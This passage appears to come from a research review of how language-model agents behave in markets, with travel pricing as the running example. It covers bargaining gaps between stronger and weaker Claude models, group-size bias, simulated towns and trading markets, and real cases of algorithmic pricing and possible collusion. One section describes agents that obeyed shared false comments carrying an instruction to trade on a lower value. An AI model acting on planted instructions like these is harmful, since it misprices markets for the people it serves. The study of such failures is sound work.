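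Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was around 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

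People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

The price gaps are estimates from a small group of volunteers, and the agents did not choose their deals at random. The employees exchanged only the goods traded in a run where every agent was Opus, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent.

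Agents rarely bargain over travel yet, but if hotels had stronger agents than most travellers, a similar gap could raise prices across a whole city without any shortage or collusion. Each deal would look fair by itself. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) points out that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got.

### How group size changes a group's choice

Baronchelli's own experiments concern choices that no individual agent favours. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a coordination task called the naming game. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't, according to a preprint of the same study (Flint, Aiello and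 colleagues, 2025). Agents remember their last five encounters and do not know they belong to a larger group.

The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's account for City St George's, University of London. Running a million language models would cost far too much, so Flint and colleagues used simulated agents. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five encounters can be in only 1,365 situations. They recorded each model's probability of choosing either word in every situation, and the simulated agents chose words according to those probabilities. Smaller tests with live models gave closely matching results.

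The experiments tested four models and 11 pairs of words, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. Sometimes the group exaggerated a preference its members already had. In other cases, agents with no initial preference reliably settled on one of the words. For the pair "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly identical preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his". Some groups even chose the word their members had initially disfavoured.

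A simplified example shows how neutral agents can produce a biased group. Suppose agents that match repeat their word, while agents that fail to match choose "her" next time with a probability of 55%. If x is the share choosing "her", a share x² of agents match on that word and a share 2x(1 − x) fail to match. The next share is therefore:

next x = x² + 0.55 × 2x(1 − x) = x + 0.1 × x(1 − x)

The share rises from an even split to 52.5%, 55.0% and 57.5%, and passes 90% after 22 rounds. A test of one agent with no history would show no preference, because the bias appears only in how the agent reacts to a mismatch.

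Chance matters less as the group grows, as in the variance formula, so the group's size determines whether this drift or chance decides the outcome. If agents choose their first words by tossing a coin, the share choosing either word typically differs from 50% by 25 percentage points in a group of four, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000. Chance can therefore easily outweigh the 2.5-point drift in the small group, but the drift decides the outcome in the large one.

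In the experiments, larger groups chose the same word more consistently, and at a large enough size, any group that reached agreement was certain to choose that word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing only four Llama agents would have missed this reversal, and testing only one large group would not have shown the size at which it began. Flint and colleagues therefore recommend testing a range of sizes.

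Other tasks may be less sensitive to group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow a majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly, while the agents' built-in bias tended to weaken.

Flint and colleagues point out that their game deliberately leaves out real-world context, and that the bias they measure is a gap between individual and group choices, not a departure from human values. They have not yet studied groups that mix models or have realistic networks of contacts. The game rewards agreement, whereas stranded travellers need their agents to choose different rooms. The game is more relevant to habits that AI travel agents might pick up from one another, such as what discount to ask for first.

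### How close these experiments come to a travel market

| Experiment | Agents in one market | Models | Money at stake | Learning over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 132 or 400 | Nine, compared in separate markets | None | None |
| Karten and colleagues | 5 sellers, or 12 sellers and 12 buyers | One or two per market | None | Agents see recent results; one model had extra training |
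| Flint and colleagues | 2 to 1 million | One per group | None, only points | Memory of five encounters |
| Anthropic | 69 | One or two Claude models | Just over $4,000, in one of four runs | None measured; a single week |

The naming game comes closest to the number of agents in a market with millions of owners, but its agents have no owners. They all draw on the same table of probabilities, and none has a budget or a client with particular needs. Project Deal had real owners with their own wishes, but all 69 owners worked for the same company and used its models.

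The customers in *Magentic Marketplace* had different requests but never returned, so a restaurant could not lose future business by disappointing them. The Crash lets sellers react to one another for a year, but its customers follow a fixed rule. It also has only five sellers, so it resembles a single air route more than a city full of hotels.

With millions of owners, the mix of agents would also change in response to the market, as travellers dropped agents that kept overpaying and developers updated their models after complaints. The only comparable change in these experiments was Karten's training of one small model. All four experiments also took place under ordinary conditions, without a shock such as an airport closure that would send every agent after the same rooms at once.

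## Experiments that hit an agent economy with a common shock

Two preprints from September 2026 report experiments in which one change reached a whole population of language-model agents. In one, agents ran the economy of a simulated tourist town and hardly changed its prices or wages, however many tourists came. In the other, agents traded a simulated share and kept its price close to its true value until they all received the same false commentary, which led them to push the price far from that value.

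### A tourist town with nearly fixed prices

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) models Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 agents. The agents work shifts, buy food and save, and some own a business whose prices and wages they can change. Tourists are not agents, and their money enters the town from an outside account.

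In the main comparison, each run lasted two simulated weeks and had a constant average flow of tourists. The table compares the quietest towns with the busiest:

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
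| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Total revenue is the number of businesses that traded multiplied by their average revenue, so the ratio of 4.62 splits into 1.50 × 3.07, apart from rounding. This means 50% more businesses made a sale, and their average revenue was about three times as high. The split is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why either figure was higher.

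The rise in revenue is also weak evidence about the agents, because nearly all of it came from tourists. Tourist spending rose by about 1,046,000 rupees and revenue by about 1,048,000, while residents spent about as much as before.

Wages and prices did depend on the agents, but they barely moved. The small rise in wages could easily be due to chance, and wages as a share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners repriced only about a dozen of the 3,981 items on the town's menus. In a typical run, about 18 of roughly 28,000 actions were attempts to set a price.

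The figure of 4.62 compares quiet towns with busy ones that had twelve times as many arrivals. Regmi and colleagues call this difference a demand shock, but no town in the comparison went from quiet to busy, so its owners never saw a surge they could react to. In separate runs, arrivals jumped for 60 simulated hours and then fell back, which temporarily raised the number of tourists in town about 14-fold. Those runs are closer to an airport closure, but the table does not include their results.

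Another experiment tested whether residents would spend a cash gift. One day into a run, the simulated government gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of a typical resident's wealth, to 20 agents chosen at random. The other 80 lived in the same town at the same time, so a difference in spending between the groups should come from the gift.

Thirteen days later, the 20 agents still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees each since the gift, compared with 1,896 for the others. The extra 200 rupees is 4% of the gift and could be due to chance. Regmi and colleagues cite estimates of 20% to 50% for human households.

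Two weeks may be too short to see much change. The correlation between residents' wealth rankings at the start and end of a run was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, although the last figure comes from a single run. The town's economy therefore did change, but so slowly that the change would hardly matter in a hotel shortage that lasts one night.

The results have other limits. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs for each condition but completed nine. They acknowledge that the menus were sticky partly because of the experiment's design, and they have not separated this from the agents' tendency to leave prices unchanged. All the runs in the table used one model, Qwen3.8-27B. In other conditions, replacing it with gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23% and raised movement between wealth groups by 62%, so a different model might also set prices differently.

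The agents were slow to adjust in other ways too. They kept inviting one another to talk even though more than 90% of invitations failed. The usual error message, that the agent was already in too many conversations, appeared 3,894 times in one run with no measurable change in behaviour. An agent that ignores such a plain message could easily miss subtler evidence that it should raise a price.

The three authors work for Karela Technologies, which has released the data and the analysis code but not the simulation. Outsiders can check the analysis but cannot rerun the simulated town with an instruction telling owners to review their prices. Regmi and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which owners would be reminded that they can raise wages, but have not run it.

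### A share price that moves with every order

In the trading study, Ross and colleagues first gave seven models (an appendix lists eight) 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched for each pair of models. As mentioned earlier, more capable pairs matched more closely. A pair's average capability and whether its models shared a provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the measure of capability.

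These results also imply that the correlation r in the variance formula is almost 0.5, since the variance of one model's remainder was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. That is far above the 0.1 in the earlier hotel example. With r near 0.5, averaging over many models reduces the typical error by only about 30%. This estimate comes from trading decisions in invented scenarios, so the correlation among AI travel agents could be quite different.

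Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which the price changed after every round:

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

The constant δ sets how strongly orders move the price. The share's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Some traders were language-model agents that received an estimate of the true value, and the rest bought and sold at random. As agents replaced random traders, the average gap between price and true value shrank for all three models tested.

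With agents alone, the average gap was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the fewest shares for each dollar of mispricing, so it corrected the price most slowly.

The agents made the price less accurate, however, when they all read eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Only 54% of Haiku's orders, 68% of Gemini's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% for all three when the comments were generic and pointed in mixed directions.

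### How much the trading study supports

The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the reversal comes from agents following it. Suppose a share's true value is $120 and its price is $100. An agent that believes the comments will value the share at between $84 and $96, depending on how it reads the percentage, and will sell when it should buy.

Obedience could also explain why the accuracy scores were near 50%. Once the price has fallen to a false estimate of, say, $90, obedient agents buy when it dips below $90 and sell when it rises above. Because the share is really worth $120, the purchases count as correct and the sales count as wrong. Agents that followed the comments perfectly could therefore score about 50% without guessing.

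The experiment also changed two things at once, since the comments were both false and shared. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would need to give different agents equally false comments that pointed in different directions. But obedience would be a problem in travel too. If a faulty feed sent every agent a false report that the hotels near the airport were full and an instruction to book downtown, the agents would probably do so.

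The link between capability and correlation is based on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models. The pairs are not independent, because each model belongs to six of them. If the weakest model answered erratically, all six of its pairs would show low correlations, and an ordinary regression would treat them as six separate observations. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often the resulting link was at least as strong as the one observed.

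Weaker models may also be less consistent, which would lower their correlations even if their underlying tendencies were as similar as those of stronger models. Ross and colleagues averaged only five answers per scenario, so some of this inconsistency probably remained in their results. As they acknowledge, the remainders are not necessarily errors. Two capable models might both trade less in a volatile market because that is sensible, just as good travel agents would all avoid a hotel an hour from the airport.

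Each simulated market contained only one model, so the simulations did not test whether a mix of capable models is riskier than a mix of weak ones. They were also small, with five runs per condition in the first experiment and three in the second. The study therefore supports the claim that shared bad information can turn helpful agents into harmful ones better than it supports its title's claim that better models can create riskier systems. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern occurs outside financial markets.

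A supply-chain experiment gives a more favourable picture of model capability. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had agents play the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next, with delays. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the chain's total costs by 70%. But even when customer demand was identical, orders varied from run to run, and the variation grew from the retailer to the factory, so the structure of the chain could still magnify the mistakes that better models made.

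### Models that amplify a fall and models that ignore it

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found both inertia and overreaction in the same simulated market. They asked three models what they would do with 300 shares after various price changes, then simulated up to 800 traders that acted with the measured probabilities. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value of $100.

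The models reacted very differently to price changes alone. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. If its shares were already worth less than it had paid, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then had an outside seller unload a large block of shares, over ten minutes in one version and in a bigger, faster sale in the other. The table gives the average deepest fall in price:

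| Agents in the market | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 6.7% | 17.3% |

With DeepSeek, 8.1 percentage points of the 17.3% fall came from amplification. The sale lowered the price, the agents sold because it had fallen, and their orders lowered it further, even though nobody had given them false information. When Wang and Saxena simulated true bad news that cut the share's value by 8%, 400 agents still pushed the price about 10% below the new value.

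How far the price fell depended heavily on when the agents made decisions. Each agent normally decided once every four minutes. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute, they sold earlier as the price fell, and the larger sale lowered the price by 35.9%. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the price fell by 13.3%.

Mixing the three models reduced the fall to 12.8%, mainly because the Luna agents did not join the selling. But all three models usually sold after reading a false headline about an investigation into the company, and 400 agents then crashed the market in every run, whether they used one model or a mixture. Mixing models therefore protects a market against shocks that the models interpret differently, but gives little protection when they all draw the same conclusion.

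The exact percentages depend on the setup. The agents sold all their shares in one order, and a market with more buyers could absorb more of them. The stored probabilities came from only nine answers per situation, but runs in which Luna made each decision live after the false headline gave nearly the same results.

### Why agents might hold still in one market and rush in another

No experiment has changed the Pokhara town's features one at a time until it behaved like the trading market, so the following explanation of the difference is an interpretation.

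One likely cause is how often the agents had to make a market decision. Every trader in Ross's simulation had to choose in each round whether to buy, sell or hold. A shop owner in Pokhara could choose from 19 kinds of action, and nothing prompted it to change a price. An owner that had to confirm each price every morning might change many more of them.

The markets also differed in how prices changed. In the trading simulations, a formula adjusted the price after every order, so agents moved it just by buying or selling. In the town, a price stayed the same until an owner changed it, even if the number of customers rose twelvefold.

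The traders also all read the same comments at the same time, whereas the residents of Pokhara woke at different times and could see only what was within 80 metres. In the simulated economy of *EconAI* (2026), adding the declaration of the US Covid-19 emergency to every agent's instructions, and changing nothing else, made unemployment spike.

The *EconAI* agents may have partly drawn on training data about what really happened in 2020. Wang and Saxena found evidence of such an effect when they replayed a false 2013 tweet from a news agency's hacked account. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President". Simulations of famous shocks may therefore be a poor guide to how agents would respond to new ones.

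Travel after an airport closure looks more like the trading market in all these respects. Revenue management software closes cheap fare classes automatically, stranded travellers ask their agents for rooms straight away, and a shared feed can give thousands of agents the same news. A guesthouse whose owner changes the rate by hand is more like Pokhara. However, most travellers need only one bed, while a trader can sell hundreds of shares, so travellers' agents would have to hold duplicate rooms or rebook repeatedly to have a similar effect.

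The size of the shock may also matter. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a population of advanced agents responded to incentives in steps, so a change either switched the whole group to a different pattern or had no effect. If travel agents behave this way, they could show no response to a 20-minute delay in a test, then all rebook at once when the delay reaches an hour.

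A simulation may also stay calm partly because of its safety checks. The agents in *SimCity* (2025), a simulation of a growing city, could occasionally make extreme decisions, such as changing a price by several orders of magnitude, and simple checks blocked these. A real hotel would want such checks too, but a simulation that includes them cannot show what would happen without them.

### Crowding when capacity is limited

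A hotel shortage also depends on capacity, which neither the Pokhara study nor Ross's study varied. The freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* is closer to the hotel case because each carrier had a daily limit. Each day for 30 days, 50 agents had one load each to send and ranked three of 20 carriers. Together the carriers could take 30% more than the expected demand, but a load was not sent if all three of its agent's choices were full.

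On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents ranked the same carrier first, depending on the run. The market then spread them across more carriers. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, while its price rose to the maximum within 13 days. When prices rose only a fifth as fast, the agents still spread out by the end of the month, because full carriers kept turning loads away.

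The correction was slow, and the average price shippers paid rose by about 80% over the month. With long lists of carriers, about one load in ten still went unserved. Stranded travellers have only one evening to make new plans, so the experiment's first day is more relevant to them than its thirtieth.

Agents did much better when they could see how much room each carrier had left that day. The first-day crowd mostly did not form, nearly every load found a carrier, and the shippers' average gain per load more than doubled. Showing carriers' true reliability instead of customer ratings made no detectable difference. Dividing the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini also had no clear effect, probably because all three favoured the same carrier.

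In the earlier experiment with two servers, by contrast, seeing one another's requests slowed the agents down. This may be because the request counts came from the previous round, whereas the carriers' figures changed after each booking. A live feed of free rooms might therefore spread travellers across a town, while one that is ten minutes old might send them all to the same hotel.

All 50 shippers used the same instructions apart from a stated priority, such as low cost or reliability, so the first-day crowd is probably a worst case. Carriers also followed a fixed pricing rule, and demand was steady. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a test for agents that run competing coffee businesses, includes shocks. Bad weather cuts the harvest, and a festival raises demand on known dates by an unknown amount. The firms have limited storage and production, and if a shop sells out, its customers go to the other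 one.

Whether more sophisticated agents ease crowding may depend on how scarce the resource is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request a resource that could serve only some of them. In the simplest version, each agent made requests at random, at a rate that matched capacity. In the most advanced versions, the agents used various small language models and adjusted their behaviour after each success or failure.

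If the resource could serve five of the seven agents, random requests would overload it in about 36% of rounds, while the advanced agents almost never did. If it could serve only two, random requests would overload it in about 32% of rounds, and the advanced agents overloaded it more often than that. The two approaches performed about equally when capacity was roughly half the number of agents. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and the random agents had an advantage because someone who knew the capacity set their request rate.

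An airport closure can push a hotel across that line. Suppose a hotel has 60 free rooms. On a busy night 80 agents might consider it, a ratio of 0.75 rooms per agent. After the closure 200 might consider it, and the ratio would fall to 0.3. If Johnson's result holds for larger models, agents that had avoided crowding on every ordinary night could do worse on the night of the closure than if they had chosen at random.

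## Field data on pricing software already in use

Economists have measured how prices changed in several real markets after some sellers adopted pricing software. Their main difficulty is that firms choose when to adopt it. A petrol station may install the software just as local business is picking up, when its margins would have risen anyway.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany's price-disclosure policy for petrol gives researchers a detailed record of prices and lets each station's software track rivals' prices.

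No public list showed which stations had installed the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations priced. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the study by two of the researchers, lists four measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classed the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this criterion, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

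Adopters might still have differed from other stations in ways that affected their margins. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect a station's margin. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may help pay for new technology across the brand. A station that adopts because its brand is promoting the software probably isn't responding to local changes, such as a new housing estate.

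On average, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but the effect depended on the competition:

| Stations in the local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| One | No increase |
| Two or three, of which only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

The published figure of almost 40% covers markets with two and three stations together. In an earlier draft, Assad and her co-authors reported on two-station markets separately. Margins there did not change when one station adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did. They also estimated the average effect of adoption at 9%, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. A margin is only a small part of the price, so if a station makes 10 cents a litre, a 40% increase in its margin adds 4 cents at the pump.

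If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no nearby rival. It did not raise margins there, which suggests that the increase elsewhere came from weaker competition. The same comparison also addresses one objection to the instrument, that a brand might have changed its pricing staff or fuel contracts when it began to promote the software. Such a change would probably have raised margins at the brand's isolated stations too.

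Where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a rival's increase. Calvano's programs learned to punish price cuts similarly, although ordinary price matching would produce much the same pattern. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. They also could not see which software each station used. If rivals bought the same product, its vendor may have coordinated their prices, whereas rivals with different products would have had to learn to coordinate by themselves.

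### Apartment rents in a slump and a recovery

The petrol study shows what happened when pricing software was used against a few close rivals, but it did not follow the market through a large change in demand. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) did this for US apartments, using data from 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, a period that includes a deep recession and a long recovery. Calder-Wang and Kim explain that revenue management began at airlines, spread to hotels and car rental, and reached apartments in about 2005.

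The names of adopters came from conference surveys, press releases and social media, so adoption did not have to be inferred from prices. By 2019, about 25% of the 37,216 buildings in the data used pricing software, and these held 34% of the apartments. Until late 2017, nearly all buildings with pricing software used either RealPage's YieldStar or the Rainmaker Group's Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage then bought LRO.

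Such software could affect rents in two ways. It could help each landlord react faster to changes in demand, or it could recommend the rents that earn the most for all its users together. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out how adopters would compare with other buildings in each case:

| | In a slump | In a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Faster reaction to demand | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
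| Coordination | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

Under either explanation, landlords who use the pricing software have more vacancies in a boom, because landlords who are slow to raise their rents attract more tenants. Only data from a slump can distinguish between the two explanations.

Adopters charged almost 4% less than buildings of similar quality in the same city in 2009, and 2.7% more in 2015. In cities where unemployment rose more, their rents also fell further behind those of similar buildings. This is strong evidence that the software reacted to demand, but the estimates are imprecise. The gain in occupancy in 2009 was small enough to be due to chance. When Calder-Wang and Kim used an instrument based on adoption in the other cities where a building's management company operated, the 2009 gap in rents grew to about 16%.

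The recession was a shared shock, although it lasted years rather than hours. Adopters moved their rents in the same direction at about the same time, and faster than their neighbours, but they were not making a shared mistake. The slower non-adopters were mostly the ones who mispriced. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-adopters' markups over cost were about 1.5 times the most profitable level in 2009 to 2011, and only about 0.7 times that level in 2016 to 2019.

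Tenants benefited from landlords who were slow to raise rents during the recovery, and stranded travellers may benefit from slow hotels in the same way. After an airport closes, a guesthouse whose owner changes rates by hand will have cheap rooms for a while. As more hotels use software, those rooms will disappear sooner, even if the final rate is no higher than the shortage justifies. As in a rental boom, both faster reaction and coordination would raise rates after a closure, so an investigator who suspected coordination would learn more from a night when a travel warning had emptied the town.

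### Was the rental software coordinating?

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods where more or fewer buildings used the same product. If the software only reacts faster, adopters' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more neighbours adopt it. If buildings are coordinating, rents should rise and occupancy should fall, because tenants have fewer cheap alternatives nearby.

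The results were consistent with coordination. When the share of a neighbourhood using YieldStar was 10 percentage points higher, rents in YieldStar buildings were about 0.4% higher and occupancy was about 0.4 points lower. For LRO the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. The share using the competing product made no significant difference in these small neighbourhoods. The same pattern could also appear if landlords' costs happened to rise where the software was spreading.

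To account for costs, they estimated how tenants choose between buildings. If one typical building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its demand. If every building in the data raises its rent by 1%, their combined demand falls by only 1.3%, because tenants cannot avoid the increase by moving to another of these buildings. A group of landlords that shares its profits therefore gains more from high rents than a landlord acting alone.

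From these estimates, Calder-Wang and Kim calculated the markup each building would charge under competition and under coordination. Subtracting each markup from the rent gives the building's implied cost under that explanation. The number of similar buildings competing with a building affects its markup but should not affect its real costs, so the better explanation is the one whose implied costs are less closely related to the strength of competition.

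Before the merger, the test favoured coordination among users of YieldStar (a score of 2.9) and among users of LRO (2.7), where scores above 1.96 are statistically significant. It found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the merged company in 2018 and 2019, when the two products were still running separately, the score for full coordination was 1.5, which is inconclusive.

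The markups calculated from the two models differed by about $25 per apartment per month in 2019. This is a difference between models, not a rent increase observed when landlords adopted the software. Across an estimated 4.2 million apartments, it comes to about $1.25 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

Twenty-five dollars is also less than 2% of the average rent in the data. One reason the figure is so small may be that 79% of the households that leave a building over its rent move to housing outside the data, where coordination among these buildings cannot affect them. Another possible reason, from a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, is that when apartments are nearly full, landlords have little room for tenants who leave a rival, so they gain little from agreeing not to compete. The same would be true of hotels near a closed airport, as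 in the earlier example of two 60-room hotels.

Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software's code and do not claim to know how coordination arose. Someone could have programmed it deliberately, or the software could have underestimated how easily tenants leave. On the second possibility, they mention a pricing experiment on Airbnb. If a platform changes the prices of a whole cluster of listings at once, guests have fewer nearby alternatives, so they seem less sensitive to price than if a single host had raised the rate. A host who relied on that estimate would charge too much. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), examines another possibility, that pooling landlords' data can change rents even if nobody colludes.

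The test would also be unreliable for flights and hotels, and Calder-Wang and Kim advise against using it where prices depend on a deadline. An airline that holds back seats for late buyers has high fares and empty seats weeks before departure, which a test designed for apartments could wrongly flag as coordination.

### The Las Vegas hotel case

The Rainmaker Group also sold pricing software to hotels, and the technology company Cendyn later bought it. In 2023, travellers who had rented rooms on the Las Vegas Strip sued the two companies and several hotel operators, including Caesars, claiming that the software had inflated room rates.

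*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the appeal court's opinion published on FindLaw, describes the main product, GuestRev, as the complaint presented it. Each hotel sent the program its own prices and occupancy, and the program recommended room rates at least once a day. A linked tool collected rivals' public prices. Hotels could let GuestRev change their rates automatically, but they did not have to accept its recommendations. According to the travellers, Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations.

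The travellers argued that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. A federal judge dismissed this claim in 2024 because the complaint did not contain enough facts to suggest such an agreement, and the travellers later dropped their appeal of that ruling. They also argued that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel had together raised prices, even without an agreement between the hotels.

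The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the remaining claim in 2025. It held that the licences did not restrain competition in the market for hotel rooms, because each hotel could still set its own rates and had a reason to undercut the others. The travellers had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The court compared the software to a market research firm that several hotels hire independently. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (Arcieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*). A judge had also dismissed a similar suit against casino hotels in Atlantic City, according to PYMNTS.

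The American Antitrust Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Its statement on the request, *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025), puts more weight than the ruling did on the hotels' private pricing data. The travellers said the software had used this data to produce recommendations that raised rates and left rooms empty.

The case provides very little evidence about prices because the courts assumed that the travellers' factual claims were true and asked only whether they would amount to a violation. No judge examined whether the software had raised room rates. But the hotels started using it at different times, from late 2004 at Caesars to about 2014 at others, so an economist with their room rates could compare early and late adopters, much as Calder-Wang and Kim did with apartments.

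### Inside a large US airline

Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, used internal data and models from a large US airline to test economists' usual assumption that a company sets the price that earns it the most. They found that the airline did not behave like a single rational decision-maker. According to a summary of the work, separate departments handle network planning, fares and revenue management. Each supplies inputs to a rule called Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, which extends Littlewood's rule to more than two fare classes.

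An earlier version of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* reports that the airline's departments coordinated poorly and that it used forecasts with persistent biases. The airline also set prices without accounting for cross-price elasticities, which measure how demand for one product changes with the price of another. For example, a traveller who finds the morning flight too expensive may take the airline's afternoon flight or fly with a competitor. If the airline ignored rivals' fares, it could have ended up with high fares by accident, like the programs in Hansen, Misra and Pai's experiment.

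Better pricing software would not necessarily help travellers. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated the fares that a single rational decision-maker would have charged and found that welfare was lower than under the airline's actual practice. Correcting only one department's biases had little effect on the market. Fish and colleagues list Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines with generative AI pricing tools. The results at these airlines may therefore be quite different depending on whether the tool replaces one forecast or the whole process. An airline's purchase of such a tool is not evidence of how many fares the tool sets.

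Calder-Wang and Kim's test in the apartment study assumes that adopters charge whatever earns the most, either for themselves or for the group. In the airline study, Hortaçsu and colleagues warn that estimates of market power may be biased if several departments really set the price. Calder-Wang and Kim compared two explanations instead of measuring the degree of coordination directly, partly because a comparison is less sensitive to errors in the model. The test could still favour the wrong explanation if the software's users made systematic mistakes.

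### When one seller reprices faster than another

Prices can also rise without collusion or mistakes if some sellers change their prices more often than others. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) explain why with a model in which sellers update prices at different speeds and can adopt rules that respond to rivals' prices.

In a simplified version with two hotels, each room costs $40 to provide. For every $10 a hotel adds to its rate, it loses ten guests, eight of them to the other hotel. If both hotels set their rates at the same time, each charges $140, sells 100 rooms and makes a $10,000 profit.

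Now let one hotel set its rate once a day while the other has software that reacts within minutes. The fast hotel always picks the rate that earns it the most that night, given the slow hotel's rate. If the slow hotel charges $10 more, the fast one finds it profitable to add $4, which sends about three guests back. The slow hotel therefore loses about seven guests instead of ten, and a higher rate becomes worthwhile:

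| | Rate | Rooms sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both set rates together | $140 | 100 | $10,000 |
| Slow hotel | $164 | 84 | $10,380 |
| Fast hotel | $149 | 109 | $11,970 |

Both hotels earn more, and every guest pays more. Neither hotel has threatened a price war, and the fast one is only choosing its most profitable rate given its rival's. The slow hotel would prefer to be the faster one, but if it only matched its rival's speed, both rates would return to $140. It may therefore accept being slower.

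Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices from five large online retailers. The data cover seven brands of allergy medicine, with more than three million price observations, according to their appendix. The retailers changed prices at regular intervals that differed by company, and the faster ones appeared to follow automatic rules that responded to rivals' prices. In a letter to the UK's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown point out that sellers can buy speed. One software company charged $79 a month for hourly repricing and $249 for a response to competitors within 90 seconds, so two customers using the same product could compete at different speeds.

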